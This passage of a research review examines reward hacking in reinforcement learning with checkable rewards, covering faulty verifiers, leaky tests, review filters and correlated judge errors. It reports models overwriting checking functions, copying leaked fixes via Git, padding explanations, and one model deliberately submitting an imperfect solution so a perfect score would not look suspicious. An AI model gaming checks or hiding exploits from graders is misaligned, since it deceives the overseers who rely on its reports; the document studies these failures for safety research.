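Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between the faulty verifier and the perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but stopping the "python" collapse required it at every second step. In most cases, the policy still learned to write the trigger, but it also solved the problem correctly. The faulty verifier then gave every answer full marks and had no further influence, so the policy learned from the occasional steps that used the perfect verifier.

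A reviewer would soon notice these planted errors, so the experiments provide little evidence about errors that the reward's writer cannot see. But they do show that an error, whether or not anyone can see it, spreads only if the policy already produces it fairly often and the verifier reliably rewards it.

### When the hacked share grows

As the previous section showed, a pass/fail reward on a single task gives no reason to expect wrong outputs to become more common relative to correct ones at the optimum. But training approaches the optimum in small steps, and the share of hacked outputs can change along the way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives the exact condition under which that share grows.

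Call the correct outputs G, the accepted errors H and the rejected outputs N. For each group, let s be the direction in which a change to the model's weights would raise the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If q is the hacked share, it grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term containing q is called hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, which always pushes that share up. The push is stronger when errors are already common and when the model can adjust errors and correct outputs separately. If every weight change affected both groups equally, s_H would equal s_G, both terms would be zero, and the share would not change.

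The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose most of the rejected programs in the coding example never sort the list. Training then pushes the policy towards sorting, which favours both the correct programs and the one that sorts but doesn't remove repeated numbers. If it favours the faulty program more, perhaps because that program is shorter, leakage is positive. If sorting usually comes with removing repeats, leakage is negative and can outweigh hack bias.

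To see how the terms combine, suppose a policy has one adjustable number for each program, so that raising one program's probability lowers all the others by the same proportion. It writes the forgetful program 12.5 percent of the time and correct programs 50 percent of the time, so q is 0.2. If the 50 percent is all one program, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 0.4, so the hacked share falls. If it is spread evenly over ten different correct programs, leakage is −0.1 and hack bias is 0.22, and the hacked share grows because each of the ten is rarer than the forgetful program and gains probability more slowly. A mistake that is always written the same way can therefore outgrow a larger but more varied set of correct answers that earn the same reward.

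Correct answers can become more common even as the hacked share of accepted answers grows. If acceptance rises from 60 to 90 percent while the hacked share rises from 20 to 30 percent, correct answers rise from 48 to 63 percent of all answers. They decline only if the correct share of accepted answers falls by a larger factor than acceptance rises.

The derivation assumes a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and it ignores sampling noise. The condition can hold at one point in training and fail at another. Engineers can't check the condition from the reward alone, because they would need to know which accepted outputs are wrong ("What independent information about correctness can repair").

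### A verifier that rewards padding

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested faults more realistic than word triggers, in a setting where they could still compute the intended reward exactly. They used sets of access rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can list every minimal set of features that settles a given decision.

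The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain decisions by citing features. The exact reward combined precision (how many of the cited features mattered) with recall (how much of a sufficient reason the explanation included), minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. This is a process reward, which grades the reasons for a decision as well as the decision. The researchers made seven kinds of degraded verifier, trained the policy against each for 150 steps, and also scored every explanation with the exact reward. The policy's exact reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

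| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Has no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy extraction | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
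| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge model | Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier is the clearest example of reward hacking. Citing more features can never make a sufficient explanation insufficient, so the policy learned to cite more than it needed. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy could reach this error easily because it already cited five or six features on average when training began.

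The outcome-only verifier failed differently, giving the policy no signal in 137 of the 150 steps because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and so scored 1. The noisy verifier did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, which shows that random error can be harmful. But the noisy verifier's scores stayed low, so an engineer would probably have noticed a problem, whereas the sufficiency verifier's scores were almost perfect.

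Selection error, the third column, is the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher. Both selection error and the sign of the verifier's average error can be measured before training. The sign shows whether the verifier is optimistic (scores too high) or pessimistic (scores too low). Together with a short pilot to see how often the reward saturates, these two measurements predicted which kind of failure a run would have. When the same amount of misranking reached the policy, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The researchers expected the policy to exploit the judge model because its scores were too high at the start of training, but the audit found few ranking errors, and training against the judge did no measurable harm.

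The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In ten further runs with other software, models and settings, training with the sufficiency verifier always gave a lower true reward than exact training, though in three the difference was within the margin of error. The loss was at most 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not explain the gap. In one model, better initial training turned a negligible loss into a clear one, which suggests that a policy may need some competence before it can exploit an error.

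The audit has a serious limitation as a defence against the blind region. It found the padding problem because the researchers included padded explanations in their test texts and had an exact reward to grade them with. A reward writer who had never thought of padding would have left out the padded explanations, and the same verifier might have passed the audit.

### Leaky tests and models that did not learn to cheat

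*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether the errors in an ordinary test suite spread in the same way. Zhang (not the Zhang whose team trained Qwen3-32B) ran a controlled experiment, publicly fixing the main predictions and pass marks in advance. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems, five times with the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and five times with about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and neither version had a KL penalty.

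The original tests accepted many programs that the larger suite rejected. Such programs made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference well within chance. The original tests raised the training score by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on new problems. Zhang could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points, half the margin set in advance. According to Gupta and Joshi, the accepted errors still had not grown when Zhang doubled the length of training to 800 steps.

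About half of these accepted programs were wrong. For the others, the stricter tests or their time limits were mostly at fault. The wrong programs contained no special tricks and read like honest attempts, which makes them the closest real counterpart to the program that forgets repeated numbers. The untrained model already made most of these mistakes. By taking 16 samples per problem before training, Zhang could predict fairly accurately which problems would reward wrong code.

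This is strong evidence against the idea that training always drives a policy toward a reward's errors. Training had some opportunity to do so, because in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive and so received all the positive reinforcement. Yet the share of false positives did not rise. The wrong programs also varied widely. On the problem with the largest persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no single repeated mistake that could become more common than the correct answers. However, training did not remove the mistakes either, and the experiment covers only small models, short programs and short runs.

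Even when a much more general exploit is available, a policy may not find it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a number puzzle in which they had to reach a target using each of several given numbers once. Each model could also edit the puzzle file and the file that checked the answer, so it could earn the reward without solving the puzzle. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

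The researchers then gave those six models preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including the 1.2 percent that passed by cheating. Reinforcement learning then led Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B to cheat on 80 to 90 percent of puzzles at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. The examples also affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the checking function, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target to a number it could reach.

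A few examples can therefore bring an exploit within a policy's reach, and those examples can come from another model's outputs that passed the same faulty check. The differences between models also matter for the wider evidence, because of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and Qwen models cheated most here.

Overwriting a checker can earn reward on every puzzle, while code that fails to handle repeated numbers can earn it only on tasks whose tests omit them. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the collapses and Zhang's flat result. However, a policy won't necessarily find an error just because it works on every task. When researchers planted eight biases in judge models, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit most of them and never exploited two ("What review removes and what it leaves").

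### When the policy models its grader

In all these experiments, the policy could find an exploit by chance, without any concept of a grader. A more capable policy might infer what its grader is likely to accept and deliberately produce an exploit that it would almost never have written by chance.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is hard to observe, because a model that pursues its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader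 rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They used training because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise a test.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed style preferences more than the early ones did, though the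 strength of the trend varied. Preferences attributed to other authorities, such as users and developers, showed little change when they were set against each other.

Training a model to exploit rewards had a similar effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points in versions trained to exploit rewards.

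Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different environments and so is reinforced more widely than a trick that works in only one. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test qualitative arguments of this kind. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, even when it is very rare at the start.

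The rise in o3 may not be typical. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always produce the effect, and whether it does may depend on the amount or variety of training.

Reward-seeking also changes which errors a policy is likely to exploit. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a reward-seeking model need not hack its reward. It might consider writing the expected test results directly into its code, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the task properly instead. But the same reasoning would lead it to keep any exploit it expected the grader to miss. Højmark and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos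 model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. A policy that reasons this way could concentrate its errors in the blind region even before reviewers removed the obvious ones.

To exploit its grader's errors reliably, a model would need an accurate idea of what the grader misses. In the o3 experiment, documents supplied the model's beliefs about the grader, so the results measure its willingness to act on such beliefs. They don't measure whether a model can discover by itself an error that the reward's writer has overlooked, which depends on how much more the model knows than the writer does.

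## What review removes and what it leaves

A reward writer can stop an error either by anticipating it and adding a check when she writes the reward, or by recognising it later when a trained policy produces it. Recognising an error is usually much easier. In the coding example, she can recognise the lookup table by reading one program, but to anticipate it she has to think of it among all the ways a program could wrongly pass four tests. Review works because of this difference, and it can remove only the errors that she failed to anticipate but can recognise.

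### Anticipating an error and recognising it

Many reward errors that the writer didn't anticipate are obvious once she sees a response that earned full marks by exploiting them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes faulty verifiers, including one that accepts the first number in a response as the final answer and one that treats printed text as proof that a program works. The paper recommends fuzzing the verifier before training, which means automatically trying many odd outputs and checking which wrong ones it accepts. Fuzzing replaces some of the work of imagining errors with the easier work of recognising them.

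People can also discover an error without reading the outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could open folders still containing the results of earlier evaluations. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tasks, while the same system scored 68.1 percent in a clean environment. The researchers discovered the problem because the agents had passed a test case that was accidentally impossible to pass honestly.

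Some researchers try to predict exploits instead. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) rates a loophole by how often the policy already produces it and how often the judge accepts it. In its set-up, a response that the policy writes 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts 10 percent of the time earns a reward about once per training step, or about 300 times in a run. This is a practical use of the reachability results in the previous section, but the method can only rank loopholes that someone has already listed, and many of the candidates came from an existing collection of hacks.

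A reward's writer can anticipate a kind of error and still fail to catch it. Someone who writes a rubric for essays may know that some essays will cite sources that don't support their claims. If neither she nor her judge model can tell which essays do this, those essays pass both the written reward and her own inspection. They are then in the blind region, which contains only wrong outputs that pass both.

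### The two filters in numbers

Suppose that on an easy task, 20 percent of a policy's outputs are correct and the reward rejects 70 percent. It wrongly accepts the other 10 percent, including 8 percent that the reward's writer would recognise as wrong and 2 percent that she would not. On a hard task, 1 percent of outputs are correct, the reward rejects 94 percent, and it wrongly accepts 4 percent that she would recognise as wrong and 1 percent that she would not.

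She reviews the accepted outputs, finds every error she can recognise and changes the reward to reject outputs with those errors. The table shows the make-up of the accepted outputs before and after this patch. The filtered model described earlier keeps the starting policy's proportions among accepted outputs, so in that model, training with a pass/fail reward approaches the table's proportions on each task.

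| Accepted outputs | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 91% | 17% | 50% |
| Wrong, recognisable | 27% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Wrong, unrecognisable | 7% | 9% | 17% | 50% |

After the patch, unrecognisable errors make up 100 percent of accepted errors on both tasks, up from 20 percent. Review still helps a lot on the easy task, where the hacked share falls from 33 percent to 9 percent. On the hard task it falls from 83 percent to 50 percent, so half of what the reward accepts is still wrong, and the reviewer catches none of these errors.

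She now finds no errors in either task, although one has more than five times the hacked share of the other. She can conclude from a clean review that the errors she can recognise are gone, but she learns very little about how many others there are. If training covers equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, about 30 percent of the final policy's outputs are wrong, and she finds none of them.

Unrecognisable errors also become more common in absolute terms, from 7 to 9 percent of the trained policy's outputs on the easy task and from 17 to 50 percent on the hard one. The patch did not make the policy any better at deceiving her. It removed other accepted outputs, and the probability they would have had went to what was left, correct answers included. The ratio of correct answers to unrecognisable errors was ten to one on the easy task and one to one on the hard task, and patching changed neither.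 If c is the share of correct outputs at the start and u the share of unrecognisable errors, the hacked share after perfect review is

u / (c + u).

So the results after review are worst where the policy rarely succeeds without exploiting a reward error. A graded reward, or learning that favours one kind of output over another, could raise or lower the share.

### When the survivors are exactly the errors the writer would miss

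In its strong form, the argument is that the errors left after review are exactly those the writer would miss. The example was built to make this true. In practice, it is true only if the reviewer is the writer or someone who recognises exactly the same errors, she judges from the same evidence that the definition of the blind region assumes, and she keeps patching and retraining until she finds nothing more.

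If someone else reviews the reward, the errors that remain are the ones that person misses. A colleague who recognises half the errors the writer cannot see would cut the final hacked share to 5 percent on the easy task and 33 percent on the hard one. A careless colleague would leave errors that the writer would have spotted at once. How much writers' and reviewers' mistakes overlap is an empirical question ("How often reward writers and reviewers share mistakes").

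When a judge model uses the same instructions to review outputs it has already accepted, it applies the same filter twice, so the shares of hacked outputs stay at 33 and 83 percent.

Whether a reviewer recognises a reward error depends as much on what the reviewer sees as on who the reviewer is. A reviewer may see only a finished program, the program together with every command the agent ran, or a thousand programs from different stages of training. An error can be invisible in the first case and obvious in the others, so "would not recognise" has a definite meaning only if we specify what the writer can examine and for how long.

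Repeating the review matters because reviewers read only samples. Suppose one of the recognisable exploits on the easy task makes up 0.1 percent of all outputs, or one in 300 accepted outputs. A reviewer who reads 100 accepted outputs has a 28 percent chance of seeing it. If she misses it and stops after one round, the exploit survives even though she would have recognised it immediately, and further training may make it common.

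Repetition also helps the reward's writer catch errors that are hard but not impossible to spot. If she has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a certain fault each time she reads an output containing it, her chance of noticing it at least once is 65 percent after ten readings and over 99 percent after fifty. She gets those repeated readings when a policy settles on one exploit, but not when the errors take a different form every time.

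Without these conditions, we can say only that review makes recognisable errors rarer. How much rarer depends on the reviewer, what she sees and how long she spends reviewing. Of the errors that remain, some are ones she could not recognise and others are ones she never came across.

### Exploits that anyone would recognise

Training often finds errors that are obvious on inspection. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained 27-billion-parameter agents on several kinds of work at once, including repairing software and building new features. Some of the software folders still contained the answers. One agent used the version-control system Git to display the real developers' fix, then applied it. Other agents copied the code they were supposed to write from leftover build files, parallel source folders or installed copies of the same software.

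In an early run, copying occurred in 12.33 percent of all attempts at the feature-building tasks and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward, a rate about three and a half times as high. These tasks resemble the hard task in the example. In an initial screening, a related model failed all eight attempts at about 82 percent of them, so honest successes were scarce and copied ones made up a large share of the successes.

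The copied code could be good, since the developers had written it. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with the finished code but would almost certainly notice the copying in the agent's commands. The Maco-RL team removed the leaks they had identified, including the revealing Git history and the leftover copies, and protected the test files against tampering. The policy could still search those places, but they no longer contained anything to copy.

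*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an equally plain exploit in a logic task. A model reads descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and must state a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks that the model's answer gives the right direction for each train. A model can pass without finding any rule by listing the eastbound trains by name.

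Models in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which developers had trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, did this repeatedly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Across all models, there were 40 such answers on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of the extra reasoning therefore went into finding ways around the task.

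The model families differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. To isolate it, Helff and colleagues trained two identical base models, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, the score and a stricter measure of success began to diverge midway through training, and the gap kept growing. Gupta and Joshi put the start of the divergence at about step 250.

The stricter check tests the same answer on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name. A real rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of names fails. When the second model trained with this check as its reward, the gap stayed near zero. The fix takes little extra work and removes the reward for listing names, though the researchers tested it on only one kind of puzzle.

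Some of the lists were less obvious than others. GPT-5 once wrote a list in the form of a general rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler possible explanation is that the model wrote its list as a rule because the task asked for one. A verifier that checks only directions gives no extra reward for disguise.

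Some wrong answers would still pass after renaming. The renamed copy keeps the colours and lengths of the cars, so an answer that joined full descriptions of every eastbound train with "or" would pass. A reviewer would quickly recognise that as an exploit. A short rule that fit these particular trains by coincidence would also pass, and a reviewer who did not know the intended rule could not tell it from a genuine solution. The patch therefore removes the exploit that a reviewer would recognise and may leave one that she would not, as we would expect from the argument, but the training experiment does not show the model moving from one to the other.

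A test suite gives the same reward for a visible exploit as for a hidden one, and the agents in these cases readily used visible ones. This is evidence against the common exaggeration that training favors errors the reward's writer can't see. Any preference for hidden errors must come either from review removing the visible ones or from a reward that depends on what a judge notices.

### Patches that hold and patches that do not

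Patching a reward seldom works the first time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also trained their agents on office tasks. A language model did part of the grading, and it was too lenient about broken tool calls, the formatted text an agent writes to use another program. One attempt received full reward although the software had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office attempt used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward collapsed.

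The researchers went back to an earlier version of the policy and deducted 0.1 from the reward for each malformed call. Training deteriorated again at step 146, so they went back again and cut the maximum length of an attempt from 150 turns to 50. After another collapse at step 187, they ended any attempt at its first malformed call and gave it no reward. Training then stayed stable until step 270. These failures were easy to notice because the reward fell each time, and the researchers would not have had that warning if an exploit had kept the reward high.

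Some repairs have worked well from the start. Gupta and Joshi report that strengthening the graders in one set of tool-use tasks cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing the agents' success. But a repair can also create new faults. In a study of coding tasks, 61.9 percent of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution, replacing false positives with false negatives.

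Another experiment in the survey shows that a patched reward can still contain visible errors. Researchers had found short strings that made a judge model approve worthless answers. They trained the judge to reject these strings, and the average number of false positives during reinforcement learning, over ten runs, dropped from 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that judges trained this way accepted between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. A person would recognise an answer padded with such a string as worthless. These errors had survived because nobody had come across them yet.

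*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing repairs usually need prior knowledge of the flaw or fix it once without monitoring what later training does. Few researchers have done such monitoring, and only seven of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

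Deleting the Git history removes an opportunity to cheat. Engineers can instead penalise whatever a detector flags, but then the policy can earn reward by evading the detector as well as by behaving honestly. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tried two detectors as penalties in training a coding agent. The policy evaded the one that looked at the wording of its outputs, but the one that read its internal activity kept working.

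In the two-filter example, removing an opportunity for error deletes part of the 8 percent of recognisable errors. A penalty for being caught can instead make part of that 8 percent unrecognisable, in which case patching raises the number of unrecognisable errors as well as their share ("Training runs that made wrong answers more convincing").

### Reviewing a whole training run

A reviewer who reads one output at a time can miss a pattern that is clear across thousands. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding biases to the reward. One judge model scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the score if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a warm tone with phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format.

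Wang and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two task sets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health questions), for eight runs in total. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the biased score had diverged from the unbiased one and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

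An auditor, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the training records, then tried to find the same step. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bias or the separate scores. A simpler monitor read three answers, with their reasoning, from each of 16 points in training and judged each point separately.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Exploited from step | Auditor's estimate | Simple monitor |
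|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | Never | – | – |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two features the policy never exploited were too rare in those tasks for it to find in time. Among the other six, the policy generally exploited features sooner if they were already associated with good answers. Self-praise took longest to spread, and over the first 60 steps the odds that an answer contained it were only about half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones. For the features that the policy exploited within 120 steps, the odds were roughly equal in the two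 groups. Changing the size of the bonus changed when the policy exploited the features, but not the order in which it did so.

Some features were also harder to produce. When prompted directly for each one, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time. The format bias spread slowly even after the policy had begun to exploit it.

The exploits damaged the policy's abilities. Training without a bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a reward for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

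The auditor flagged all six hacked runs. Its largest error in dating the start of the hacking was 82 steps, in the format run, where the change was gradual and plausible starting points ranged from step 301 to step 443. General-purpose coding agents given the same records also flagged all six runs but dated them less accurately. The simple monitor missed three, and showing it the scores did not help. Ending a health answer with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more looks suspicious only when a reviewer sees that early answers seldom end this way and late, high-scoring ones repeatedly do.

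The comparison doesn't prove that looking across time caused the difference in results, because the auditor also had tools and used about sixteen times as much text as the monitor. The detectors were tested only on hacked runs, so the tests don't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm on a healthy one.

Detecting a problem proved easier than identifying its cause. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, one version of the auditor noticed the "feel free" phrases but reported the exploit as answers getting longer, and another reported it as self-praise. An engineer who trusted the first report might penalize long answers and leave the bonus for the phrase in place, and reviewers would have to find the same exploit again in the next round.

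The injected biases are also easier to find than a true blind region. The second judge rewarded self-praise because it was instructed to, not because it mistook self-praise for quality. Wang and colleagues note that most of their exploits left traces in wording or structure, and that finding subtler ones may require outside evaluation or human help. Their result shows that a reviewer can find a reward error without knowing about it in advance if the error changes the policy's outputs in a way she can see and has reason to question.

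### Comparing agents' work

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested comparison more directly. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 517 records of coding agents at work, 249 without cheating and the rest with some form of it. Three software engineers checked the records. Language models then looked for the cheating, either in one record at a time or in groups of up to ten.

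The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent on single records and 63 percent on groups of ten. These are macro-averaged F1 scores. The F1 score for cheating combines the share of cheats a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and the macro average is the mean of that score and the equivalent score for honest records. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest record when it reviewed records one at a time, but it missed most of the cheating. Its score also rose the most when it could compare records, by 34 percentage points.

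Models reviewing groups of attempts were better at naming the kind of cheating when most of the group was honest. This suggests that review becomes harder late in training, once a policy cheats on nearly every attempt, because a reviewer comparing the attempts has few honest ones for contrast. Wang and colleagues' auditor got around this by going back to the early stages of the run.

Models named some kinds of exploit much more accurately than others. Deshpande and colleagues call an exploit syntactic if it tampers with the mechanics of evaluation, for example by deleting a test or writing the expected results into the code. A semantic exploit satisfies the literal request but defeats its purpose, for example by drawing on leaked information or by padding code with comments to make it look careful. Models' scores for naming the right kind of exploit ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for syntactic ones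 and from 0.0 to 0.4 for semantic ones. These scores cover only records that a model had already flagged, so the low semantic scores show that models mostly failed to say what was wrong, which an engineer needs to know to write a patch. They don't show that models overlooked the semantic exploits altogether.

Models often wrongly let a record pass because the user in it had accepted the result, or because the agent had admitted that its solution was inefficient. They also tended to treat code that defeated the purpose of a task as ordinary poor engineering, even when given more explicit instructions about what to look for.

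The benchmark cannot contain errors that people are unable to see, because engineers had to recognise every exploit before it was added. They rejected about a fifth of the proposed records, more often in the categories where cheating is a matter of judgement. A competent engineer with time to read the record can therefore recognise the semantic exploits that the models missed. If a language model does all the reviewing, many of these exploits may go undetected.

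## How often reward writers and reviewers share mistakes

The previous section assumed that a colleague could recognise half of the errors a reward's writer cannot see. If writers and reviewers share knowledge and habits, which is the argument's fourth premise, the colleague may catch far fewer. Most measurements of shared mistakes compare language models with one another, which is useful here because language models increasingly write and review rewards.

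### Why raw agreement misleads

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will usually agree even if their errors are independent. In that case, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent. Two models with independent errors that are each right half the time match on only 50 percent.

Error consistency, a measure first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Then

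error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If the two models with 90 percent accuracy match on 88 percent of questions, the result is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33, which is a third of the way from independence to complete overlap.

This measure counts two different wrong answers as a match, although a difference between the answers would have exposed at least one mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to fix this. For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and w is the average of 1/(number of options − 1), then

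chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)w.

CAPA is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 for independent models, negative for models that agree less often than chance would predict, and at most 1. With four options and accuracies a₁ = a₂ = 0.8, chance agreement is 0.653, so an observed agreement of 0.75 gives a CAPA of 0.28.

A simpler measure is agreement when both err, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. On four-option questions, models that picked at random among the wrong options would agree one third of the time.

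### Shared errors on exam questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60 percent of the time on the Helm questions. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 percent of the time.

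Models from the same company shared more errors, but on Helm, accuracy mattered more. In a regression, having the same developer added 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

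Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain some apparent shared mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 percent of questions. Those questions could account for up to 3 of every 40 apparent errors by a model that scores 60 percent, and up to 3 of every 10 by a model that scores 90 percent. Two good models that both answered such a question correctly would seem to share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors common to GPT-4.1 and Claude models on a small set of difficult science questions, and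 lists flawed questions among the possible causes.

Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated people would often choose the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A wrong answer that tempts both the reward's writer and the reviewer will get through review, and it makes little difference why it tempts them.

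Both teams also tested how shared errors affect grading. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models, working without an answer key, mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent.

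Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. This overrated models weaker than the judge, because they got credit for every mistake they shared with it, and underrated stronger models, because they lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. Such a judge would reward shared mistakes from the first step of training, before optimization had changed the policy.

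### Two reviewers and one false claim

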